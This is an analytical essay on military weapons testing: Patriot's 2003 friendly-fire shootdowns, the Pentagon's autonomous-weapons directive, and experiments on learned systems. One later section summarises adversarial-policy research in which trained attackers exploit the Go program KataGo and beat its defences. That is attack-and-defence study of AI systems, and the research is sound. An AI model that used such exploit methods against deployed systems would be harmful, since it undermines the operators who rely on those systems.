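The Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) upgrade gave Patriot better software and radar, and an interceptor that destroys its target by colliding with it. Eleven successful developmental tests came before the operational tests, and FlightGlobal reported at the time that DOT&E had certified them as realistic.

The operational tests went less well. In February 2002 two of three attempted intercepts missed, according to the Missile Defense Agency, which ran the tests with the Army. In March the missiles hit their targets, but the test did not meet all its objectives (Missile Defense Agency, *PAC-3 Test Conducted, Targets Intercepted*, 2002). The April test was meant to show that Patriot could correctly classify two ballistic missiles and destroy both at once, but one interceptor hit and the other failed to launch (Missile Defense Agency, *PAC-3 Test Conducted*, 2002).

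DOT&E concluded that PAC-3 had not demonstrated "ripple fire", in which a battery launches interceptors in quick succession, as Army doctrine called for against ballistic missiles. Engineers corrected a software fault that had caused an early failure to launch two missiles together. The IOT&E also showed that Patriot did not meet all the thresholds for its key performance parameters, the few requirements that a programme is least free to relax.

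After the Pentagon deferred the full-rate decision, Patriot stayed in low-rate production for most of two decades. The Army had already ordered 92 of the new missiles in three low-rate batches. It ordered another 72 the next year and then bought them in two-year lots. In its survey of late programmes, DOT&E put the delay at 17 years or more. In early 2018, it expected officials to make the full-rate decision later that fiscal year, covering both the whole system and a newer interceptor.

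With war approaching, the Army deployed the new missiles. Pentagon officials later said they were satisfied that the Army had first solved the technical problems found in testing, according to Defense Daily's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*. DOT&E's director had expressed a general concern in the office's *Annual Report FY 2002* (2002) about pressure to deploy new weapons without adequate tests.

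### Two aircraft in eleven days

Up to 40 American Patriot fire units and 22 from four allied countries went to Iraq. Their task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, though crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success.

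On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query to the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement.

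On 2 April two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the crews' decisions. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the war.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave officers time for a second look. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries below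 him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted position, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to the F/A-18.

### What testing had shown, and what it could have shown

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in every 20,500. By the zero-failure arithmetic, testers would have had to fly about 61,000 ordinary sorties past Patriot batteries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such event, which no test programme could do. But Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. Shootdowns were rare mainly because Patriot seldom fired. A test that concentrated on the moments when the computer recommended firing would have needed far fewer flights, provided it included friendly aircraft that looked suspicious.

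The Tornado looked suspicious because Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. Programmers had based the criteria on the many types of missile available worldwide. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Army could have found this fault before the war by flying one aircraft, with its IFF switched off, on ordinary approaches to an airfield near a battery, or by feeding recorded landings into the software. Whether anyone did this before 2003 is not public. DOT&E wrote a few years after the war that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators that load it with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft".

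Patriot and IBCS both follow rules that programmers wrote. This made Patriot's classification fault fairly easy to explain, because investigators could compare the Tornado's flight path with the criteria and recommend narrower ones. A classifier trained on examples has no such list of criteria to inspect or narrow. The two systems therefore provide direct evidence about integration faults but only indirect evidence about learned components. The closest parallel with learned components is that Patriot's criteria, which were based on missiles from around the world, performed badly in one particular war.

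Tests and exercises had already shown that the identification equipment was unreliable. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly. More testing would have added little here, because the Pentagon had the evidence and did not act on it.

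The individual fault in the Tornado was different. The ground crew checked its Mode 4 equipment before engine start, and it worked. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission, and thought a power failure was the most likely reason. Some power failures gave no cockpit warning, so the crew did not know to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF. Cutting the power in a bench test and watching the display could have revealed the missing warning. But the aircraft was British, so Americans reviewing Patriot had no reason to request that test. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a warning for every type of failure and an IFF check with a control authority after each take-off.

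Tornados could also identify themselves by Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes. The board suspected that poor communications had made the codes harder to get, since the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they never saw the wider air picture, which might have shown that the track was friendly.

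Before deployment, testers could have deliberately cut a battery off and watched what its crew did with an ambiguous track, even though no test could have predicted that one battery's equipment would arrive late. The problem was larger than one battery. The Defense Science Board noted that people tended to assume that Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships routinely shared and matched their tracks, when the necessary links and software were "simply not there". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) called for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

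A joint test with aircraft, ships and several batteries could have exposed these gaps, but the Pentagon was badly equipped to run one. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2002 found that the services' separate test ranges were too limited and too poorly connected to support consistent joint testing. The ranges were poorly connected in much the same way as the forces, so Patriot could go through its own programme's tests without anyone finding out how it worked with the rest of the air defences.

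The interference behind the false track on 2 April would have been harder to find. It depended on conditions at a particular place and time, and a test with one or two batteries might never have reproduced it. No pre-fielding test could have covered the order that followed, because commanders adopted the standby procedure only after the Tornado's loss. They had at most eleven days to try it out. A change in how people use software can introduce a fault just as a change in the code can, and even a short rehearsal might have shown that ordering a battery in automatic mode to "ready" amounted to ordering it to fire.

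Hawley thinks the deepest cause was the Army's trust in automation, and he says the evidence was available long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to confuse with a warhead. Early studies, including his own, concluded that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary air threats, and the Army at first instructed Patriot units not to use it. The Army came to rely on automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot used it against Scud missiles. Hawley set out the risks in a 1992 working paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened.

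Hawley also writes that some of the same kinds of incident had occurred in operational tests before 2003. If so, testers had seen the problem and the Army went to war without fixing it. But he was describing his own ignored warnings, and DOT&E's public summary of the 2002 test mentions missed thresholds but not friendly aircraft, so it is hard to know how clearly the tests showed the problem. Other evidence does support his account of the training. The British inquiry found that the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In its own briefing, the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

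The system was trusted this much because a crew facing a heavy missile attack has no time to examine each track. The Defense Science Board accepted that such attacks would need largely automatic operation, but objected that this war involved only nine ballistic missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties. The remedy adopted in 2003 shows how hard it is to protect friendly aircraft and still stop missiles. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for units to get that approval. The order protected aircraft but more or less took Patriot out of the war, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

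### What a stricter gate would have changed

Holding IBCS back was the right decision given the evidence in 2016. If one Patriot battery breaks down, the others keep working, but a command system shared by many batteries can fail for all of them at once. Units could also keep using the command systems they already had.

Keeping the older Patriot system also carried risks. IBCS is supposed to provide the links and shared air picture that the Defense Science Board described as missing in 2005, but its full-rate approval came 20 years after the shootdowns. In the meantime, the Army modified Patriot's software, added checks to the firing process and taught crews to question the computer's output. These changes helped, but a battery still depended mainly on its own radar. The old system's dangers strengthened the case for accepting a flawed replacement, but they did not justify accepting one that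 would probably stop working within a day.

A firm no-go on Patriot's PAC-3 upgrade in 2002 would probably have changed less than it seems. Nothing in the public record shows that the thresholds PAC-3 is known to have missed led to the shootdowns, and its launch failures certainly did not. Refusing production would have kept the new interceptors out of Iraq, but most of the firings there used the older type. The batteries would still have deployed, with an automatic mode that had been in the system since 1984 and crews trained to trust it. The production decision covered only the upgrade, and no new decision was due on the rest of the system.

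The Army now runs a limited user test of each major Patriot software release, which gives it a regular chance to re-examine the whole system. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in these tests, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for.

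## The special review for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon had no policy on weapons that can choose their own targets until November 2012, when Ashton Carter, who had approved production of the FCS spin-outs, signed Directive 3000.09. Patriot's automatic mode had by then been in service for 28 years. The latest public version of the directive took effect in January 2023. Under it, three of the Pentagon's top officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the ordinary milestone reviews.

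The senior review is stricter in one respect than the law on operational testing. The Pentagon may buy a weapon after an unfavourable DOT&E report, but if the senior reviewers do not approve a system, the directive's flowchart leads to the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Weapons that an operator watches and can stop also count. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

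The definitions depend on who picks the target, not on how advanced the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon may use a learned model to find, identify and rank targets and to time its shot, provided an operator makes the selection. The eight drones from the earlier example could fall into any of three categories:

- *Unarmed.* The drones report positions to the artillery. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms.
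- *Armed, with a soldier choosing each truck.* The drones are semi-autonomous. They have to meet the directive's testing rules but do not need the senior review.
- *Armed, with orders to attack any truck of a certain type inside a box on the map.* The drones are autonomous and need the senior review.

A software update alone might move the drones from the second category to the third. The directive covers such changes by requiring a review when a modification makes an existing weapon autonomous.

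The first category is a bigger gap. If the detector on an unarmed drone labels an ambulance as a truck and a busy command post accepts the label, the resulting artillery fire kills the same people that an autonomous drone might have killed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, argues that the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring much more of the network under review. But it is hard to decide where such a weapon ends, because maps and radios also influence what a commander fires at. Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

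Homing missiles are a borderline case. A missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. The loss of Lieutenant White's aircraft in 2003 showed that whether a missile attacks only what its operator selected depends on what is in the sky as well as on its design.

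### The flowchart

The flowchart has four questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process without a senior review.

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or will it be used only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Does it defend crewed platforms or installations against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision and against equipment, not people?
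3. Does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, under the same two restrictions?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment?

The weapons left for the senior review are mainly those that search for targets, work without supervision, or select people as targets.

A system like Patriot would very probably be exempt under the second question, since operators supervise it while it defends bases against missiles. The exemption makes sense for heavy missile attacks, and the directive's testing rules still apply, but the two fatal errors of 2003 involved a weapon of this kind.

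The exemptions have grown since the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), when they covered the static defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 version added the third exemption and extended the second to networked defence, where the weapon can be away from what it protects. It no longer requires senior review for a robot boat's supervised gun that picks its own targets among attacking drones. The third exemption is also looser than the second because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed.

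The 2023 version also dropped a rule about lost communications. The 2012 text required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not start choosing new targets if it lost its link. Under the current definitions, a weapon intended to choose new targets in that situation would count as autonomous and need a review unless it was exempt. The old rule was still useful because it set a requirement for how the weapon behaved when the enemy jammed its link, whatever its designers intended.

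The armed service that wants the weapon normally answers the flowchart's questions itself. The directive calls for written reasons when a service claims an exemption. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon will advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if asked. A service that interprets an exemption broadly could therefore avoid review without any outside official checking its reasoning. But commanders later need senior approval to use an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover.

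### Who signs, and on what evidence

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign at both gates. The third signatory differs between the gates, as the table shows.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, training and tactics allow it |
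| Limits on attacks | The design keeps to the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Tests | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests assess performance under those conditions and have shown that the system can be reprogrammed quickly |
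| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Both gates also require systems that use AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

DOT&E sits on the working group but does not sign the approvals. At the second gate, the officials must verify that tests assess the weapon's reliability and effectiveness, but the directive sets no score that the weapon must reach. They could approve a weapon with poor test results if they thought the risk acceptable, much as Carter approved the spin-outs in 2009.

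The item on limits appears only at the first gate, when the panel is judging a design. For a learned detector, the risk to non-targets depends heavily on what the model learned in training, which the panel cannot determine from a design. The directive's general rules call for tests of whether the weapon stays within its limits, so a careful panel would ask for those results before fielding, even without a separate item on the list.

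A service that uses the rapid acquisition route to avoid Milestone C still needs the senior approval. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, whatever the acquisition method, and it explicitly names middle-tier programmes and prototypes.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that exception, although other parts of the directive, and two other directives, still require a legal review of every weapon. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days of granting it and to give the reason, the system and the expected duration. Congress may therefore learn of a waiver after the weapon is already in use.

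### What the tests must show

The testing rules apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under the directive, whether or not they need the senior review. Engineers must verify the hardware and software, and developmental and operational tests must be realistic. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which for a network of drones could include leaving gaps in an area they are searching together.

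In 2012 the Pentagon wrote that these measures would "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. In 2023 it changed "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence", which is more accurate because no finite number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will perform against such an enemy. But the section on testing still opens with "to ensure".

The word "sufficient" makes the new wording difficult to apply. Sixty missions without a failure may be sufficient evidence that drones usually find trucks, but not that they almost never attack their own side. A usable standard needs both a failure rate and a level of confidence, and the directive gives neither. It requires only that the standard fit the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and it leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds.

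The 2023 text also narrowed the kind of enemy that testers must consider to one "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Some limit is reasonable because testers can't try everything, but this one requires someone to judge in advance which countermeasures an enemy will find practicable.

*Changes after testing.* The 2012 directive required a regression test of the software after any change that followed the main operational test, to confirm that critical safety features still worked. The 2023 version drops the term "regression test" but requires testing for the same purpose by the "best-available" methods, automated where feasible. Testers must still identify any new "operating states".

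An operating state is what the system is doing, such as when an armed drone is searching, tracking, attacking or flying home. The 2012 rules required testing of each new state and let DOT&E order a new operational test of the whole system if the possible moves between states had changed. The 2023 rules made both steps subject to DOT&E's direction, which leaves more decisions to an office that has since lost many of its staff.

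The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets this rule as covering changes that result from machine learning. The directive does not mention machine learning, but the interpretation is sensible because the directive calls for tests after "any further changes". The rule about operating states fits learned software less well. A retrained detector may label as trucks objects it used to label as tractors, while the drone keeps the same four states and the same moves between them. A programme that checked only for new states would therefore not test the retrained detector.

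The rule on retesting also begins "After IOT&E", but programmes on the alternative test pathway have no IOT&E. A separate paragraph, which is not tied to IOT&E, requires each service to watch for changes in the design or environment that call for more testing. The Pentagon could reasonably rely on that paragraph, but the next version of the directive should make clear how retesting works for programmes without IOT&E.

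*Rapid reprogramming.* Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data, and the fielding review requires a demonstration. This is useful when an enemy introduces a new decoy. But if engineers can change a weapon in a week, testers need to be able to retest it in the same week, and the directive sets no comparable requirement for fast retesting.

A new senior review is needed only if a change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures takes it substantially outside what the officials approved. This is a good list of the ways conditions of use can drift from test conditions. "Substantially" is again left to judgement, and a long series of small retrainings might never trigger a review, even if together they produced a very different weapon.

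The Pentagon gives more detailed advice on testing in separate documents. DOT&E's Manual 5000.101 covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a guidebook covers developmental tests. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It would therefore apply to the unarmed drones' truck detector, even though the drones would fall outside the American senior review.

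A GAO survey suggests that some American programmes are not ready for the monitoring that the fielding review demands. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the Pentagon office that helps teach programmes about these tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO thought the office was unlikely to fill the rest.

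### A mostly secret record

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. The services may not have proposed any weapon that needed one, the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted, or the prospect of a review may have discouraged them.

After the 2023 revision, officials stopped giving even this much information. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. In August 2023 a senior official working on autonomy said that the process had started, but that he was unsure how much he could reveal because it was "not unclassified". The Pentagon was launching Replicator at the time, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive drones within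 two years. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said Replicator's systems were not synonymous with autonomous weapons.

Congress has since required the Pentagon, under the fiscal 2025 defence act, to report every year on the autonomous weapons it has approved, the waivers it has granted and the systems under review. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The act allows a classified annex, as AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* notes, so the details could stay secret.

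In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Taken literally, the official's statement suggests that few if any AI weapons had passed the second gate and entered service. But it may not cover older automatic defences that follow hand-written rules, or weapons that had passed only the first gate.

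The public can't judge how well the review works while its record is secret. If officials had approved five weapons, the public could not tell whether they had first sent two back for repairs or had approved all five without reading the test data. A list of approvals would not be enough, because Congress would also need to know which faults the reviews caught and which appeared later in use. The public knows how Patriot failed in 2003 because investigators published their findings after three airmen had died.

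Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes for autonomous weapons, but called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns they raise. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). He thought it clarified what the policy meant. Advocates and experts interviewed by Breaking Defense agreed that the flowchart and the working group made the process easier to follow without adding major limits. In the Department of Defense announcement, Hicks promised that the Pentagon would develop and use all its weapons responsibly and lawfully.

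The critics and the officials therefore largely agree about what changed in 2023 but disagree about whether a review is enough, and test results could not settle the ethical part of that dispute. On safety, the officials have a better case than critics sometimes allow, because the directive covers enemy action, training and monitoring as well as whether the weapon works. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". That fairly describes the requirements on paper, but there was no public example of a completed review to show that officials applied them rigorously.

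The Pentagon has also caused confusion by describing the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. CSIS had already pointed out that the directive does not require a human in the loop. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which an officer may exercise by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

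### The update ordered in June 2026

President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 gates are still the latest that outsiders can examine. The Pentagon may have changed the directive without publishing the new version, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. If so, the law requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

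The memorandum does not make clear what an update might contain. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI but also calls for rigorous testing. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, to be published only "where appropriate".

The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the 2023 directive asks testers to confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements do not mention netting over vehicles, the tests might not include it either. The memorandum's definition would give testers reason to try conditions that the designers had not planned for, where a learned detector is most likely to behave unexpectedly.

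Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, which is a good argument for reviewing it yearly. But a weapon that takes five years to develop could then face quite different rules at its two gates. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the Pentagon would move too fast and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what changes officials were considering. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Military users do have a strong interest in reliability, but the Army proceeded with IBCS testing against DOT&E's advice, which shows that schedules can temporarily outweigh that interest.

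In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would write the senior review into law and require operators to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. That would give DOT&E a stronger role than its current seat on the working group. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting DOT&E's funding by two-thirds.

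The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Of the proposed changes, this would best show whether the review works, because officials could compare what went wrong in use with what the reviewers had examined. Records of near misses would be especially valuable. For example, if a crew had stopped Patriot from firing at a landing jet before the war, a record of the incident might have led someone to check its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles.

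More weapons may soon need the senior review. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under the directive, a weapon that selected and attacked targets in this way would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and would need the review unless it was defensive or non-lethal. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027.

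## Experiments on learned systems

The senior review relies on realistic tests, but most public experiments on learned components come from outside the armed forces and involve search-and-rescue drones, board games and simulated teamwork. They are still useful to a review board because their published scores show which faults a standard test misses.

### Detectors in changed conditions

Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested software much like the truck detector in the earlier drone example. They trained three detectors of different designs to find people in aerial photographs. One set of photographs showed wilderness from high altitude, and the other showed staged rescue scenes from lower down. They altered the test photographs to imitate nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and poor light, each at three strengths. They set each detector's confidence threshold, the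 score above which it reports a person, on unaltered photographs and kept it the same throughout, since a drone crew can't retune a detector mid-mission.

The table gives the percentage of people each detector found in the lower-altitude set.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 88 | 89 | 89 |
| Heavy rain | 78 | 84 | 86 |
| Heavy smoke | 30 | 32 | 39 |
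| Heavy dust | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 33% of the light | 42 | 26 | 18 |
| 13% of the light | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5% of the light | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No detector found anyone in the darkest pictures of either set, although their light level corresponds only to dim dusk. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because a measure that covers all thresholds also fell to almost zero.

A review board that saw only the clean scores could have approved any of the three, and an average over all conditions might not have revealed the problem either. If 5 per cent of the test pictures were taken at dusk, a detector that finds 89 per cent of people by day and nobody at dusk would score about 85 per cent overall, and the board could mistake it for one that is slightly weaker in all conditions.

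The failure would also be hard for an operator to notice. When a detector missed people, the screen looked the same as it would over an empty field. It usually drew the box in the right place around anyone it still found, so there would be few obvious mistakes to see. If all eight of the army's drones carried the same model, a commander might take their agreement as confirmation that no one was there.

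Strong glare had the opposite effect, raising Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655 on the lower-altitude set, while the detector still found 63 per cent of people. A test report that gave only the share of people found would leave out most of this problem.

It is hard to predict a detector's performance in one condition from its performance in another. Heavy smoke and heavy dust reduced picture contrast by almost the same amount, but YOLOv11 found 39 per cent of people in the smoke and 6 per cent in the dust. Heavy rain hardly affected detection in the lower-altitude set, but in the wilderness set the three detectors found between 0.3 and 6 per cent of people. This is probably partly because the simulated streaks grew with picture size, while most people in both sets took up a similar number of pixels. A programme that changes the camera on its drone therefore can't assume that its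 old rain results still hold.

The researchers tried to repair the detectors by retraining them on pictures with mildly and moderately reduced light, then tested them on the darkest level, which they had kept out of the training. The share of people found rose from zero to between 6 and 19 per cent. But RT-DETR became worse by more than three percentage points in 17 of the 24 other altered conditions. On 300 real night pictures from another drone data set, YOLOv11 found two of 759 people before the retraining and four afterwards. A board that saw only the improvement on artificial darkness would have overestimated the repair's success.

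The real night pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show city streets and the researchers did not run the same test on daytime pictures of those streets. The work is also a preprint by two high-school students, who did not match their artificial conditions to measurements from real disasters. But they released their code and every score, and small errors in the simulation could not explain a fall from 89 per cent to zero. They recommend thermal infrared cameras for night searches, but warm ground can hide a warm truck, so an army would have to test those cameras separately.

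Weather also affects the detectors that defenders use against drones. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found that simulated snow reduced their accuracy most, followed by fog and then rain. This order was the same for every version of the detector, so testers could probably use an old version to decide which weather deserves the most test flights, but they could not use it to predict how much accuracy a new version would lose. When the researchers scored the position of the detector's boxes more strictly, the standard deviation of the loss across versions rose from at most 1.4 percentage points to between 5.8 and 7.4. Rain and fog together did less harm than either alone, so adding the separate losses would have overestimated the combined loss.

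Testers can start such comparisons cheaply with simulated images. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, six baseline detectors, and test sets that mix weather conditions. It is meant to help researchers build software that flags, during use, when a detector is likely to be wrong. An army could use such software to tell commanders when not to trust a screen that shows no detections.

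### Opponents that learn

An enemy, unlike bad weather, looks for a detector's weak points. The clearest experiments on this come from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human and learned mostly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program built solely to beat KataGo.

The attacking program trained by playing against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. It won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although its strategy was weak by ordinary standards. It got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo failed to protect until it was too late. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

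Ordinary tests would have been very unlikely to reveal this fault. KataGo had an excellent record against strong players, who had little reason to try a plan that loses to a competent amateur. More games of the same kind would have made the record look better without helping testers find the fault.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from examples of the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which the defender trained against weaknesses an attacker had found. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one to see whether the network's design caused the vulnerability.

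The defended program never lost to the original attacker, so the first defence seemed completely effective. The researchers then trained new attackers against the defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the known attack | A slight variant of it | 92% | 8% |
| Examples of the known attack | A new trick that wins by giving and taking stones | 91% | 6% |
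| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A variant from the final round | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A variant from a separately trained attacker | 81% | Under 5% |

The different network also lost to ring attacks. Defended programs lost less often when they searched more positions before each move. The program trained for nine rounds still lost 42 per cent of games to the final attacker when it searched 65,536 positions per move. With the same amount of search, KataGo's official version of May 2024 lost 56 per cent of games to a different attacker.

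The version of KataGo that came out of the nine rounds beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds but still lost to attackers that trained against its final version. A programme office that repeated only the original attack on a repaired weapon could likewise truthfully report no losses, even if a new attack would defeat the weapon. The review board therefore needs a test in which the opposing team starts work after the design is frozen and has enough time and computing power to find a new attack.

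The Go results apply only partly to drones. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position they chose and play as many games as their computing power allowed. An enemy with a captured drone might be able to copy its software and do something similar in a simulator, but would then have to make the attack work with real trucks and netting. On the other hand, a Go program should be easy to defend because the attacker can make only legal moves and the defender is much stronger in ordinary play, and a truck detector has neither advantage.

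Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem. A program that always plays an equally strong copy of itself may never explore positions that it misjudges.

### Partners that did not train together

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that cooperating agents trained by self-play, with copies of themselves, settle on conventions specific to that training run. An agent from another run may have learned different conventions, and then the two fail to coordinate even though each works well with its usual partner.

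Suppose two drones must split the search of a valley. In half of the training runs, the lower-numbered drone learns to search the north and the other the south. In the rest, they learn the reverse. Two drones from the same run will always search the whole valley. If an army pairs drones from different runs at random, half of the pairs will have learned opposite conventions, and both drones will search the same half. A programme that only tests drones from the same run together would miss this problem and report a perfect score.

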